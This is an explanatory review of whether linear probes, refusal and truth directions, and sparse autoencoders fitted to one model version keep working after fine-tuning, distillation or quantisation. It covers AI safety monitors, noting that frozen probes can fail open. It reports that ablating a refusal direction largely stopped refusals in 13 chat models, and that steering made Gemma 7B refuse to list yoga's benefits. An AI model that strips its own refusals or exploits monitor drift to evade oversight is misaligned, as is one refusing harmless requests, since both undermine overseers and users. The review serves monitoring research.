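# Reusing linear probes and concept directions after a model is fine-tuned

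## What is being reused, and what does it mean for it to keep working?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a text to predict a property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is true. A concept direction is a vector in the same space of numbers along which such a property varies. AI companies use probes to monitor their models, and researchers use concept directions to study what a model represents and to change how it behaves. Each probe or direction comes from one version of a model. Developers keep training, adapting and replacing their models, so an old probe or direction may not work on the new version.

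### Activations

A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vector has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them instead of replacing them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step from layer l to the next as

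h′ = hₗ + Attn(hₗ)

hₗ₊₁ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where hₗ is a token's vector on entry to layer l. The attention step, Attn, brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network, works on each token's vector separately. The running sum is the residual stream. An activation, in most work on probes, is the value of that sum at one layer for one token. Every later layer takes its input from the same sum, so a change to an activation in the middle of the stack can alter everything the model computes afterwards.

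### Probes and thresholds

To train a probe, a researcher picks a layer, runs some labelled inputs through the model, records the activations and fits an ordinary classifier to them. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, follows a typical recipe. The inputs come from XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which violent vocabulary turns up in both kinds: a safe prompt may ask how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe partner how to kill a person. Tsatsos averages each prompt's activations over its last eight tokens and then standardises every coordinate: subtract the mean over the training prompts, divide by the standard deviation. Call the result x. The probe's score is

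s(x) = w·x + b

with one weight per coordinate in w and a single offset b. Logistic regression chooses w and b to make

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ s(xᵢ)))

as small as possible, where yᵢ is +1 for an unsafe prompt and −1 for a safe one. Each term in the sum is large when the probe puts a prompt confidently on the wrong side. The constant C sets how much those errors count against the penalty on large weights. The score depends only on where x lies along w, so an activation can move any distance at right angles to w without changing it.

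A probe needs a threshold to turn its scores into decisions. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the threshold using 1,000 or 5,000 harmless prompts. They choose the lowest score that at most 1% of those prompts reach, and the probe flags any input that scores at or above it. The threshold determines the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs flagged, and the true-positive rate, which is the share of harmful inputs flagged. Together, these two rates are called the operating point. Researchers often also report the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

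### Concept directions and what they can do

The usual way to find a concept direction needs no optimisation. Take a set P of inputs that have the property and a set N of inputs that lack it, average the activations of each, and subtract:

r = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = (1/|P|) Σ h(p) − (1/|N|) Σ h(n)

where the first sum runs over the inputs p in P and the second over the inputs n in N. Arditi and colleagues computed such difference-in-means vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The vector can also serve as a probe: project each activation onto r and, as in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), put the threshold halfway between the average scores of the two classes.

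Logistic regression and difference-in-means can give quite different vectors for the same data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, consider a model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, where the two are not at right angles. If the unrelated feature varies from statement to statement, logistic regression tilts its boundary to cancel the interference. This improves classification but moves the weight vector w away from the truth direction, while the difference in means r stays on it. They also show that, with unlimited data and equal covariance in both classes, multiplying r by the inverse of the activations' within-class covariance matrix gives the direction logistic regression finds.

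A direction has causal uses as well as diagnostic ones. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs:

h → h + λr

A positive λ pushes the model towards the concept and a negative λ pushes it away. Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. With r̂ for r scaled to length one,

h → h − r̂r̂ᵀh

Here r̂ᵀh is a single number, the amount of r̂ in h, and the formula subtracts that much of r̂ from h. If a behaviour disappears under ablation, it depended on the direction.

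Arditi and colleagues ablated and added a single refusal direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the direction at every layer and token largely stopped the refusals. Adding the same vector at the layer it came from made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

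### How a model changes

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token over a very large body of text. The result is a base model, and all later training is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, adjusts the weights to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Distillation trains one model on text from a stronger one. For example, DeepSeek fine-tuned existing base models on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1.

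Other people then change the model again. Many use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each chosen weight matrix W unchanged and adds a product BA of two thin matrices. The operator can load BA at run time or merge it permanently into W. Operators also quantise models, storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Eventually the developer publishes a new release, which can change more than the weights. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, puts a default system block before the user's message, which Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not do.

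Most of these steps do not change the number of layers or the length of the vectors, which makes reuse possible. The old w still has the right number of entries, so the formula returns a score on the new model, though that score may be meaningless. When the vector length changes, the old probe cannot run, so Shire and Kim left out the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3.

### Why reuse matters

Commercial systems already use probes as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that its findings informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Google's Gemini. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes anything it flags as cyber-related to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it.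 Probes are attractive because they need little extra compute, since the monitored model computes its activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a linear probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a pass through a small separate model, Gemma 3 4B.

A probe takes more work to maintain when the model underneath it changes. The production probe of Cunningham and colleagues runs on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it guards, so a successor would need either the old probe or a new one. Fitting a new probe is fairly easy, since a few hundred labelled examples are enough by Tsatsos's account. Good labels and proper testing are harder to get, and developers are unlikely to want to repeat that work for every release. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity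 experts curate and label part of their data, then measured nine separate error rates on material ranging from short attack requests to harmless coding prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. Cunningham and colleagues had people try to break their whole system for an estimated 1,736 hours.

It is less clear how often companies keep using an old probe after updating a model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, describes changing the model while leaving the monitor frozen as an ordinary part of deployment. Shire and Kim assume this in their study and make no claim about any particular deployed system. Measurements of reuse come almost entirely from open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, not from Gemini or Claude, and some production probes are more complex than linear ones.

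### Four meanings of "the probe transfers"

Someone who reports that a probe "transfers" or "survives" may mean any of the following.

- A refit probe works. A fresh probe, trained on the changed model's activations, separates the classes well. The old probe plays no part in this.
- The frozen probe still ranks inputs correctly. With its old weights, offset and input scaling, it still scores harmful inputs above harmless ones. AUC measures this.
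- The frozen threshold still gives the same error rates.
- The direction still changes behaviour when someone adds it to the new model's activations or ablates it.

Which of these matters depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know whether fine-tuning erased a concept only needs to refit the probe, but a company that runs a monitor needs the monitor's error rates to stay stable.

A toy model in which each activation is a pair of numbers shows how much the claims differ. The probe's score is the first number, and the probe flags any prompt that scores 3 or more. In the original model, adding (4, 0) to a harmless prompt's activation causes a refusal.

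| Model | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Frozen scores: harmless | Frozen scores: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0), (1, 0) | (4, 0), (5, 0) | 0, 1 | 4, 5 |
| Update A | (0, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 4), (1, 4) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Update B | (3, 0), (4, 0) | (7, 0), (8, 0) | 3, 4 | 7, 8 |
| Update C | (0, 0), (1, 0) | (4, 0), (5, 0) | 0, 1 | 4, 5 |

After update A, harmful and harmless prompts differ only in the second number. A refit probe separates them perfectly, but the frozen probe gives both kinds the same scores, so its AUC is 0.5. Update B adds 3 to the first number of every prompt. Each harmful prompt still scores higher than each harmless one, so the AUC stays at 1, but the frozen threshold now flags every harmless prompt. Update C changes only the layers after the probe's layer, so the activations the probe reads and the decisions it makes stay the same. The later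 layers no longer use the first number in determining whether the model refuses, so adding (4, 0) has no effect.

Real models show the same gaps. Duan found that fine-tuning often degraded a frozen probe, and that retraining the probe recovered most of the loss. Shire and Kim compared frozen probes before and after public model updates in 18 cases. AUC never moved by more than 0.0058, but in the worst case the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, that would raise the number of false alarms from about 10,000 to about 150,000. They call this failing closed, which they define as the false-positive rate at least doubling. A guardrail fails open when the rate falls to half or less, which makes it more permissive than its operator set it to be.

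A direction can classify a concept accurately but steer the model poorly, even when the model hasn't changed. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on true and false statements about cities, then shifted activations along each probe's direction to make the model label false statements about Spanish vocabulary as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-in-means direction 0.77, although the two probes classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model the scores were 0.55 and 0.58, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on the model. One possible cause is what *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls "dead weight", where a probe puts a large weight on a direction that has almost no influence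 on the model's output.

A direction can also be a poor probe but an effective steering vector. Marks and Tegmark derived another direction from likely and unlikely text that was neither true nor false. It did worse than chance as a truth probe on some datasets, but as a steering vector it scored 0.70 in LLaMA-2-13B on the vocabulary statements, perhaps because true translations also tend to be probable text.

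## Which changes inside a model break a frozen probe?

Further training usually moves all of a model's activations, but a probe's score changes only when they move along its weight vector w. If each activation has 4,096 entries, movement in the 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to w has no effect.

Even so, a small movement along w can matter. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA for 25 steps and measured how far the average harmless prompt moved, with each coordinate in units of its standard deviation. Training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, moved it 28.9 units at a cosine of −0.0013 with w, or about 0.04 units along w. Training on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF moved it 51.2 units at a cosine of 0.041. This movement was within 2.4 degrees of a right angle to w, but it still came to about 2.1 units along w, roughly fifty times as far as with Alpaca.

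### Same behaviour, different coordinates

A model's activations can change without any change in its behaviour. For example, doubling the final activation and halving the output matrix that turns it into next-token scores leaves the model's output unchanged, but doubles the probe's w·x for every input.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a general version of this. Take two models that give identical output scores on every input. If each model's final activations span the whole space and its output matrix has full rank, then one model's final activations are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. If the output layers have offsets, a constant vector may be added too:

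h′ = Ah + t

A probe has to change with the coordinates. If g is the map from old activations to new ones, the correct new probe is f′ = f∘g⁻¹, which undoes the map and then applies the old probe. A frozen probe leaves out the undoing, so its score on the new model is

w·h′ + b = (Aᵀw)·h + w·t + b

A probe with weights Aᵀw and offset b + w·t would give this score on the old model. The w·t term moves every score by the same amount. If Aᵀw is a longer or shorter copy of w, the scores spread out or bunch up. If Aᵀw points in a new direction, the score depends on a different mixture of features.

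The proof holds exactly only for the final layer and for models with identical outputs. Most probes read middle layers, and developers fine-tune models to change their outputs, so the formula is at best an approximation for most reused probes.

Lee and Kondor also treat several probes together, stacking the weight vectors of k probes as the rows of a matrix W. Adding a vector v with Wv = 0 to an activation changes none of the k scores, so they call the space of such vectors the "probe-invisible subspace". The remaining space, the "probe-visible quotient", has at most k dimensions, and two models only need to match there for all the probes to carry over. Lee and Kondor tested this on synthetic data with five probes, fitting a linear map between two models' visible spaces from unlabelled pairs of activations. Concepts within the span of the five weight vectors transferred with 99% accuracy,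 but a concept outside it reached only 52%, about chance. Accuracy fell smoothly as they rotated a concept out of the span.

In a test on real models, eleven probes were transferred from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to Mistral-7B through a fitted map, without using any labels from Mistral. On Mistral, the AUC was 0.97 for sentiment and 0.93 for toxicity, but for jailbreaking it fell from 0.97 on Qwen to 0.67. Because of the map, these probes were not frozen.

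### Shifts and changes in spread

To see how each change affects error rates, suppose the probe's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for harmless prompts and 2.5 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts. The class separation d′, which is the gap between the means divided by the standard deviation σ, is 2.5.

The AUC follows from d′. Draw one harmful and one harmless score at random and subtract. The difference is also normal, with mean d′σ and variance σ² + σ² = 2σ². The harmful score is higher when the difference is positive, so

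AUC = Φ(d′σ / σ√2) = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For d′ = 2.5 this gives Φ(1.77) = 0.96. The table applies five conditions to the same probe and threshold.

| Change | Harmless scores (mean, SD) | Harmful scores (mean, SD) | AUC | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | 2.5, 1 | 0.96 | 1.0% | 57% |
| Every score rises by 0.6 | 0.6, 1 | 3.1, 1 | 0.96 | 4.2% | 78% |
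| Every score grows by a quarter | 0, 1.25 | 3.125, 1.25 | 0.96 | 3.1% | 74% |
| Spread grows by a quarter, means stay | 0, 1.25 | 2.5, 1.25 | 0.92 | 3.1% | 55% |
| Class difference rotates by 30° | 0, 1 | 2.17, 1 | 0.94 | 1.0% | 43% |

A shift, like update B in the earlier toy example, harms a frozen probe only by changing the error rates at its threshold. Adding a concept direction still has the same effect as before if the later layers respond as they did. Ablation is riskier because it sets the component along the direction to zero, which may no longer be a normal value after a shift. For catching misuse, a downward shift is worse than an upward one. If every score fell by 0.6, the probe would catch only 33% of harmful prompts, though its AUC would still be 0.96.

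A wider spread of scores doesn't damage the ranking if the gap between the classes grows in proportion, and only the error rates change. If the gap stays the same or shrinks, harmful and harmless scores overlap more and the AUC falls too. Refitting the probe can recover the loss only if another direction separates the classes better.

In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) simulated a shift and a weakened signal separately. A large shift left the AUC at 0.804 but lowered accuracy at the old threshold from 0.735 to 0.550, and choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. Shrinking the informative direction to 0.6 or 0.3 of its size, with the other directions unchanged, lowered the AUC to 0.759 and 0.670, and a new threshold recovered only 17% and 37% of the lost accuracy. To tell the two apart, Varshney regressed the new scores on the old ones for the same prompts.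 The slope stayed at 1 under the shift and fell to 0.69 and 0.45 when the signal weakened.

In real updates, the mean and spread of a probe's scores usually change together. Shire and Kim took harmless prompts' scores from before an update, adjusted them to the mean and standard deviation measured afterwards, and counted how many crossed the old threshold. This matched the real change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases, compared with 46 when they adjusted only the mean. Among the 22 cases where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, adjusting both matched 17 and adjusting only the mean matched 9. The method needs scores from the updated model, so it can explain a change in the rate but not predict one. The models had at most 9 billion parameters.

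### Rotation

A rotation changes the direction that separates the classes. Let r be the difference between the class means and Σ the average covariance matrix within the two classes. For any probe,

d′ = w·r / √(wᵀΣw)

If both classes are round clouds with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, then wᵀΣw = σ²‖w‖² and

d′ = (‖r‖/σ) cos φ

where φ is the angle between w and r. The best probe for round clouds points along r, so φ starts at zero. If an update rotates r by θ without changing its length, φ becomes θ and the frozen probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation. At 30° the share is 0.87, so d′ falls from 2.5 to 2.17 and the AUC from 0.96 to 0.94. At 60° the AUC would be 0.81, and at 90° it would be 0.5.

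Rotation therefore makes the frozen probe worse at ranking prompts and, at a fixed threshold, at detecting harmful ones. The table assumes that the average harmless prompt stays where it was, so false positives don't change. A refit probe performs as well as before because it can align with the rotated r. Steering with the old vector has a weaker effect because that vector points only partly along the new class difference.

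Real probes can do better than the cosine rule predicts. Tsatsos measured rotations of 30° to 35° in four distilled models, for which the rule predicts that probes keep a share of 0.82 to 0.86. The probes kept 0.88 to 0.98, but the uncertainty on each share is more than 0.1 either way, so this evidence is only suggestive.

One likely reason is that activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that activations on its truthfulness data, from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. When variance is this uneven, a small rotation can ruin a probe even though a much larger one can leave it unharmed, as two examples with two coordinates show. In these examples, the best probe weights each coordinate by the difference between its class means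 divided by its variance.

- Let the standard deviations be 1 and 10 and the class difference (2.5, 2.5). The best weights are (2.5, 0.025), so the probe almost ignores the noisy coordinate. If the class difference becomes (2.5, −2.5), it has rotated by 90°, but d′ falls only from 2.51 to 2.46.
- Let the standard deviations be 1 and 0.1 and the class difference (2.5, 0.25). The best weights are (2.5, 25), because the second coordinate is so reliable. If the class difference becomes (2.5, −0.25), it has rotated by 11°. The two contributions now cancel, d′ falls from 3.54 to 0, and the AUC drops from 0.99 to 0.5.

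An exact replacement for cos θ does exist. If w′ is the best probe for the updated model, the frozen probe keeps a share

wᵀΣw′ / (√(wᵀΣw) √(w′ᵀΣw′))

This is a cosine between the two probes that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. It is 0.98 for the first example and 0 for the second. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested a similar measure that uses the covariance of all the data rather than the covariance within each class. They moved probes between datasets within one model, not between versions of a model. A linear fit from their weighted cosine to the AUC explained at least 93% of the variation in every setting they tried, while the plain cosine explained as little as 6%. Computing the weighted cosine requires labelled data from the new setting, which is enough to measure the AUC directly.

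### What the later layers do with the direction

Update C in the toy example left the probe's scores alone but stopped steering from working, because only the later layers had changed.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain what steering depends on. Adding a small vector v to an activation changes the model's output scores by about Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of those scores with respect to the activation. J summarises all the later layers. Let m mark the words that express a concept, such as "cannot" for refusal, with a 1 for each of them and a 0 for every other word. The change in their total probability is then approximately

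σ(Jv) × σ(m) × corr(m, Jv)

with standard deviations and the correlation weighted by the model's current output probabilities. The first factor is how strongly v affects the output at all. The second is small when the concept's words are very unlikely in that context, or already near certain. The third is whether v favours those words over others, and when it is negative, steering suppresses the concept. The later layers' weights enter through J, so fine-tuning them can change the effect of an unchanged v.

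Shafran and Geva found that J amplifies few directions. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the output was sensitive mainly to about 23 to 47 effective directions, or 0.7% to 1.2% of the activation's width, and these directions varied with context. Linear probes affected the output less than difference-in-means vectors did. Shafran and Geva didn't compare a model before and after an update, so applying their results to fine-tuning is an inference from the formula.

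Probes and steering vectors also need different corrections when the activations change. If the activations go from h to h′ = Ah + t, a steering vector r becomes Ar, while a probe's weight vector w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw. For example, if an update makes one coordinate ten times larger, the correction multiplies the steering vector's entry for that coordinate by ten and divides the probe's weight by ten. The two corrections are the same when A is a pure rotation.

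In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) applied separate corrections of this kind between three instruction-tuned models from different families, each with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUC. Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 model pairs, although nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

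### Why cosine similarity misleads

Researchers often summarise an update by the cosine between the old and new concept directions. The cosine ignores how unevenly activations vary and depends on each coordinate's units. Suppose the class difference is (100, 1, 0) in the old model and (100, 0, 1) in the new one. The raw cosine is 0.9999. If the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1,000 and the others 1, dividing by the standard deviations gives (0.1, 1, 0) and (0.1, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.01. The large first entry may also be noise, because with 100 prompts in each class its standard error is about 141. Another sample could reverse its sign in one model and bring the raw cosine close to −1.

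*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small number of exceptionally large channels as pervasive in language models. Tsatsos compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its distilled successor on eight overlapping sets of training prompts, and the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99. Dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations gave an average cosine of 0.82, with an interval of ±0.007.

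If a probe standardizes activations, the stored means and standard deviations are part of the probe, and replacing them with the new model's values gives a different probe. When a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01 drifts by 0.05, its scaled value moves by five, which can change the score a lot. To compare two probes' weights, Tsatsos first divides each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, so that both sets of weights apply to raw activations.

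Sampling noise lowers cosines as well. Varshney shows that if a researcher splits n prompts per class into two halves and computes a difference-in-means direction from each, the expected cosine between them is about

1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

where d is the activation's width and ρ is the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation of a single coordinate. With n = 512, d = 4,096 and ρ = 3, two estimates of the same direction would have a cosine of only 0.22. For harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, ρ was 33 to 61, and 256 prompts per class gave cosines of 0.98 to 0.99. Varshney then simulated quantisation of that model, using 89 prompts per class. At 8 bits the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.9999 with the original, so there was no detectable movement. At 4 bits the cosine was 0.965, against 0.980 between two halves of the data within the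 4-bit model, a gap larger than sampling noise explains.

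## How much does fine-tuning change a model's internal representations?

Many studies report that fine-tuning changes a model's internals only slightly, mostly by strengthening or redirecting what the model learned in pretraining. This doesn't justify reusing old probes without testing them, because the studies usually average over ordinary text and over all directions in activation space, while a probe reads one direction, often on the kind of text that post-training targets.

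### From BERT to modern models

Early evidence came from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) compared BERT before and after training on three tasks: grammatical parsing, inference between sentences and question answering. It used representational similarity analysis, which measures how similar a model's activations are for each pair of sentences, then compares those similarities between two models. On Wikipedia sentences, the top layers changed most and the layers near the input changed very little. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues, 2020) also found larger changes in higher layers, in BERT and two related models. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) reports that even the higher layers kept a correlation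 above 0.5 with their original representations.

Representational similarity analysis does not detect rotation. If fine-tuning rotated every activation in the same way, each pair of sentences would stay as similar as before, so the two models would match perfectly under this analysis, but a frozen probe could fail completely.

Later work looked at what the model computes. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) used synthetic tasks and found that fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capabilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper" that made them look different, and a few steps of further training on a related task brought back a capability the wrapper had hidden. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied entity tracking (keeping track of things a text mentions) in models that had improved at it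 after fine-tuning on mathematics. The base model and its fine-tuned versions mainly used the same circuit, a small set of connected components. The fine-tuned models did better than the whole base model even when they ran only the circuit found in the base model.

These results suggest that a refit probe will usually find the information it needs. They are weaker evidence about how a frozen probe will perform, because a circuit can perform the same function while its activations point in new directions.

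The pattern across layers also holds in newer models. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, translation and question answering. The largest changes were in roughly the last tenth of the layers. Most probes read earlier layers, which change less, but a steering vector has to act through the late layers too. Smaller models also changed more. The average divergence between attention patterns before and after fine-tuning was about 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and below 1 in Llama-2-7B. If that trend continues, experiments on small models overstate the change in large ones, but a few models are weak evidence for a trend.

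### Where a model stores facts

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their post-trained versions using causal tracing, which locates the activations that carry a fact. They used pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They stored the activations from the true statement, then ran the false one and replaced its activation at one layer and one token with the stored one. If the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that activation carried some of the fact. They repeated this for every layer and token to map which activations carry the fact.

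The maps for base and chat models were almost the same. Across seven sets of statements, the correlation between them was 0.98 to 0.998 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.984 to 0.999 in Mistral-7B. Versions with only supervised fine-tuning had similar correlations, except for a Mistral version on negated Spanish translations. That version usually called the false statements true, so almost any replacement appeared to work.

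The correlations probably overstate the similarity. Only three token positions matter much, and Du and colleagues set the weaker half of each map's range to zero, so most of both maps is zero. At individual points, the maps differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some sets were also small, with as few as 11 pairs. The maps also show only where a fact acts, not the direction that represents it.

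In a second experiment, putting a base model's activation into the chat model nearly always restored the "TRUE" answer, while putting a chat model's activation into the base model often failed to. Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's representations of knowledge still work after post-training, which also develops new ones.

The failures matter more for frozen probes, because a frozen probe is fitted to the old model and then applied to the new model's activations. Putting a base-model activation into the chat model does the reverse, since new layers process an old representation, much as they do when someone steers a chat model with a base-model vector. The comparison between probes and layers is loose, because a model's later layers use far more of an activation than a linear probe does, and Du and colleagues' truth probes did carry over from base to chat models.

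### Web text and chat

How similar two models' activations look depends heavily on the text used to compare them. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, found, for each text in a set, the ten others with the closest activations at a given layer. They then scored the similarity of two layers by the average share of these neighbours they had in common. On web text, Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version matched well at corresponding depths throughout. On prompts that test instruction-following, the match was much weaker in the later layers. This was a single pair of models, but it suggests that a comparison on web text can miss the changes that instruction tuning was meant to produce.

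G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a sharper contrast in Llama-3.1-70B, which is larger than most models in this literature. They studied eight quantities related to uncertainty, such as how surprising the latest token was. For each quantity, they grouped layer 21 activations into bins by value and averaged each bin, which gave a curve through activation space. They then compared the curves' directions by cosine similarity, matching bins with equal values.

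| Comparison with the base model on web text | Cosine between curves | Similarity ignoring rotation (CKA) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct model on the same web text | 0.33 to 0.74 for seven of eight quantities | low only for one quantity |
| Instruct model on its own chat replies | −0.06 to −0.38 for all eight | at least 0.79 for six of eight |

On the instruct model's own replies, most curves kept their shape but pointed in new directions. A measure that ignores rotation would show little change. Nearest-neighbour scores based on cosine distance also ignore rotation, so the strong match Wolfram and Schein found on web text doesn't show that directions stayed the same.

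The comparison with chat replies changes the model and the text at once. G. and Lindsey partly separated the two effects by keeping the instruct model and chat format fixed and replacing the model's own replies with another model's. The directions for the two sets of replies were nearly as far apart as those in the original comparison, so much of the difference may depend on whether the model wrote the text. G. and Lindsey didn't compute the base model's curves on those chat replies, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the rotation fine-tuning caused. Someone who fits a probe to a base model on web text and then monitors a chat model's replies faces both changes anyway.

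### Reusing sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each vector, or feature, often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Python programming. Applying a base model's autoencoder to the chat model tests thousands of the base model's directions at once.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained autoencoders on a middle layer of three base models and their chat versions. They replaced the chat model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They reported this as the percentage of loss recovered, where 100% means the predictions were no worse and 0% means they were as bad as with the activations set to zero. The results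 for Mistral-7B-Instruct were as follows.

| | Base model's autoencoder | Chat model's autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 98.85% | 99.01% |
| Variance explained | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Average features active per token | 126 | 101 |

Loss recovered is a lenient measure of the difference between the two autoencoders, which score almost the same on it. Its baseline sets the activations to zero, which raises the prediction loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so a fairly poor reconstruction can still score close to 100%. Kissane and colleagues themselves call this baseline very unrealistic. The base model's autoencoder left 39.1% of the variance unexplained, about a quarter more than the other's 30.8%, even though it used more features.

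They also left out tokens with exceptionally large activations, because the reused autoencoders failed on them. These made up fewer than 1% of tokens and were mainly start-of-text markers and newlines. Training the reused autoencoders on another 5 million tokens fixed the failure, compared with the 800 million tokens used to train an autoencoder from scratch.

The autoencoder didn't transfer at all on Gemma v1 2B. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between that model's base and chat weights. A follow-up, *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer*, also concludes that transfer depends on the model and how it was fine-tuned.

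Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, widened the comparison to six model pairs with 2 to 9 billion parameters, at three depths in each model. The base autoencoders' reconstruction was 7 to 8% worse on chat models reading chat text than on base models reading web text. Changing the text while keeping the base model accounted for about 5 points of this loss, and changing the model for only 2 to 3. The Qwen2.5 models had hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

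Good reconstruction might only mean that the activations barely changed. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran base and chat models on the same web text and compared their activations at each token. The cosine similarity was below 0.9 for 13.0% of tokens at early layers, 12.7% at late layers and 17.1% at middle layers, where people often place probes. At a cosine of 0.9, the old and new activations are about 26° apart, and the part of the new activation perpendicular to the old one is 44% of the new one's length.

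The old dictionary still described these diverging tokens fairly well, with an error 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the base and chat activations. But only 10 to 50% of the features active in at least one model on such a token were active in both. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that the features stay usable but fine-tuning changes which inputs activate them. Their causal evidence comes from refusal in one 2-billion-parameter model. They measured overlap only on tokens chosen because their activations diverged, so the figures don't measure how much the active features change on typical text.

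Feature drift would be a problem for a frozen probe even if the probe's direction still existed in the fine-tuned model. Suppose a feature responds to descriptions of violence in the base model, but to requests for help with violence after fine-tuning. A probe along that feature would still give plausible scores, but it would flag different inputs.

### What is new in a chat model

Researchers can learn one dictionary for the base and chat models together instead of reusing an old one. They do this with a crosscoder, an autoencoder that takes activations from both models and learns one vector per model for each concept. If the base model's vector shrinks to zero, the concept seems to exist only in the chat model.

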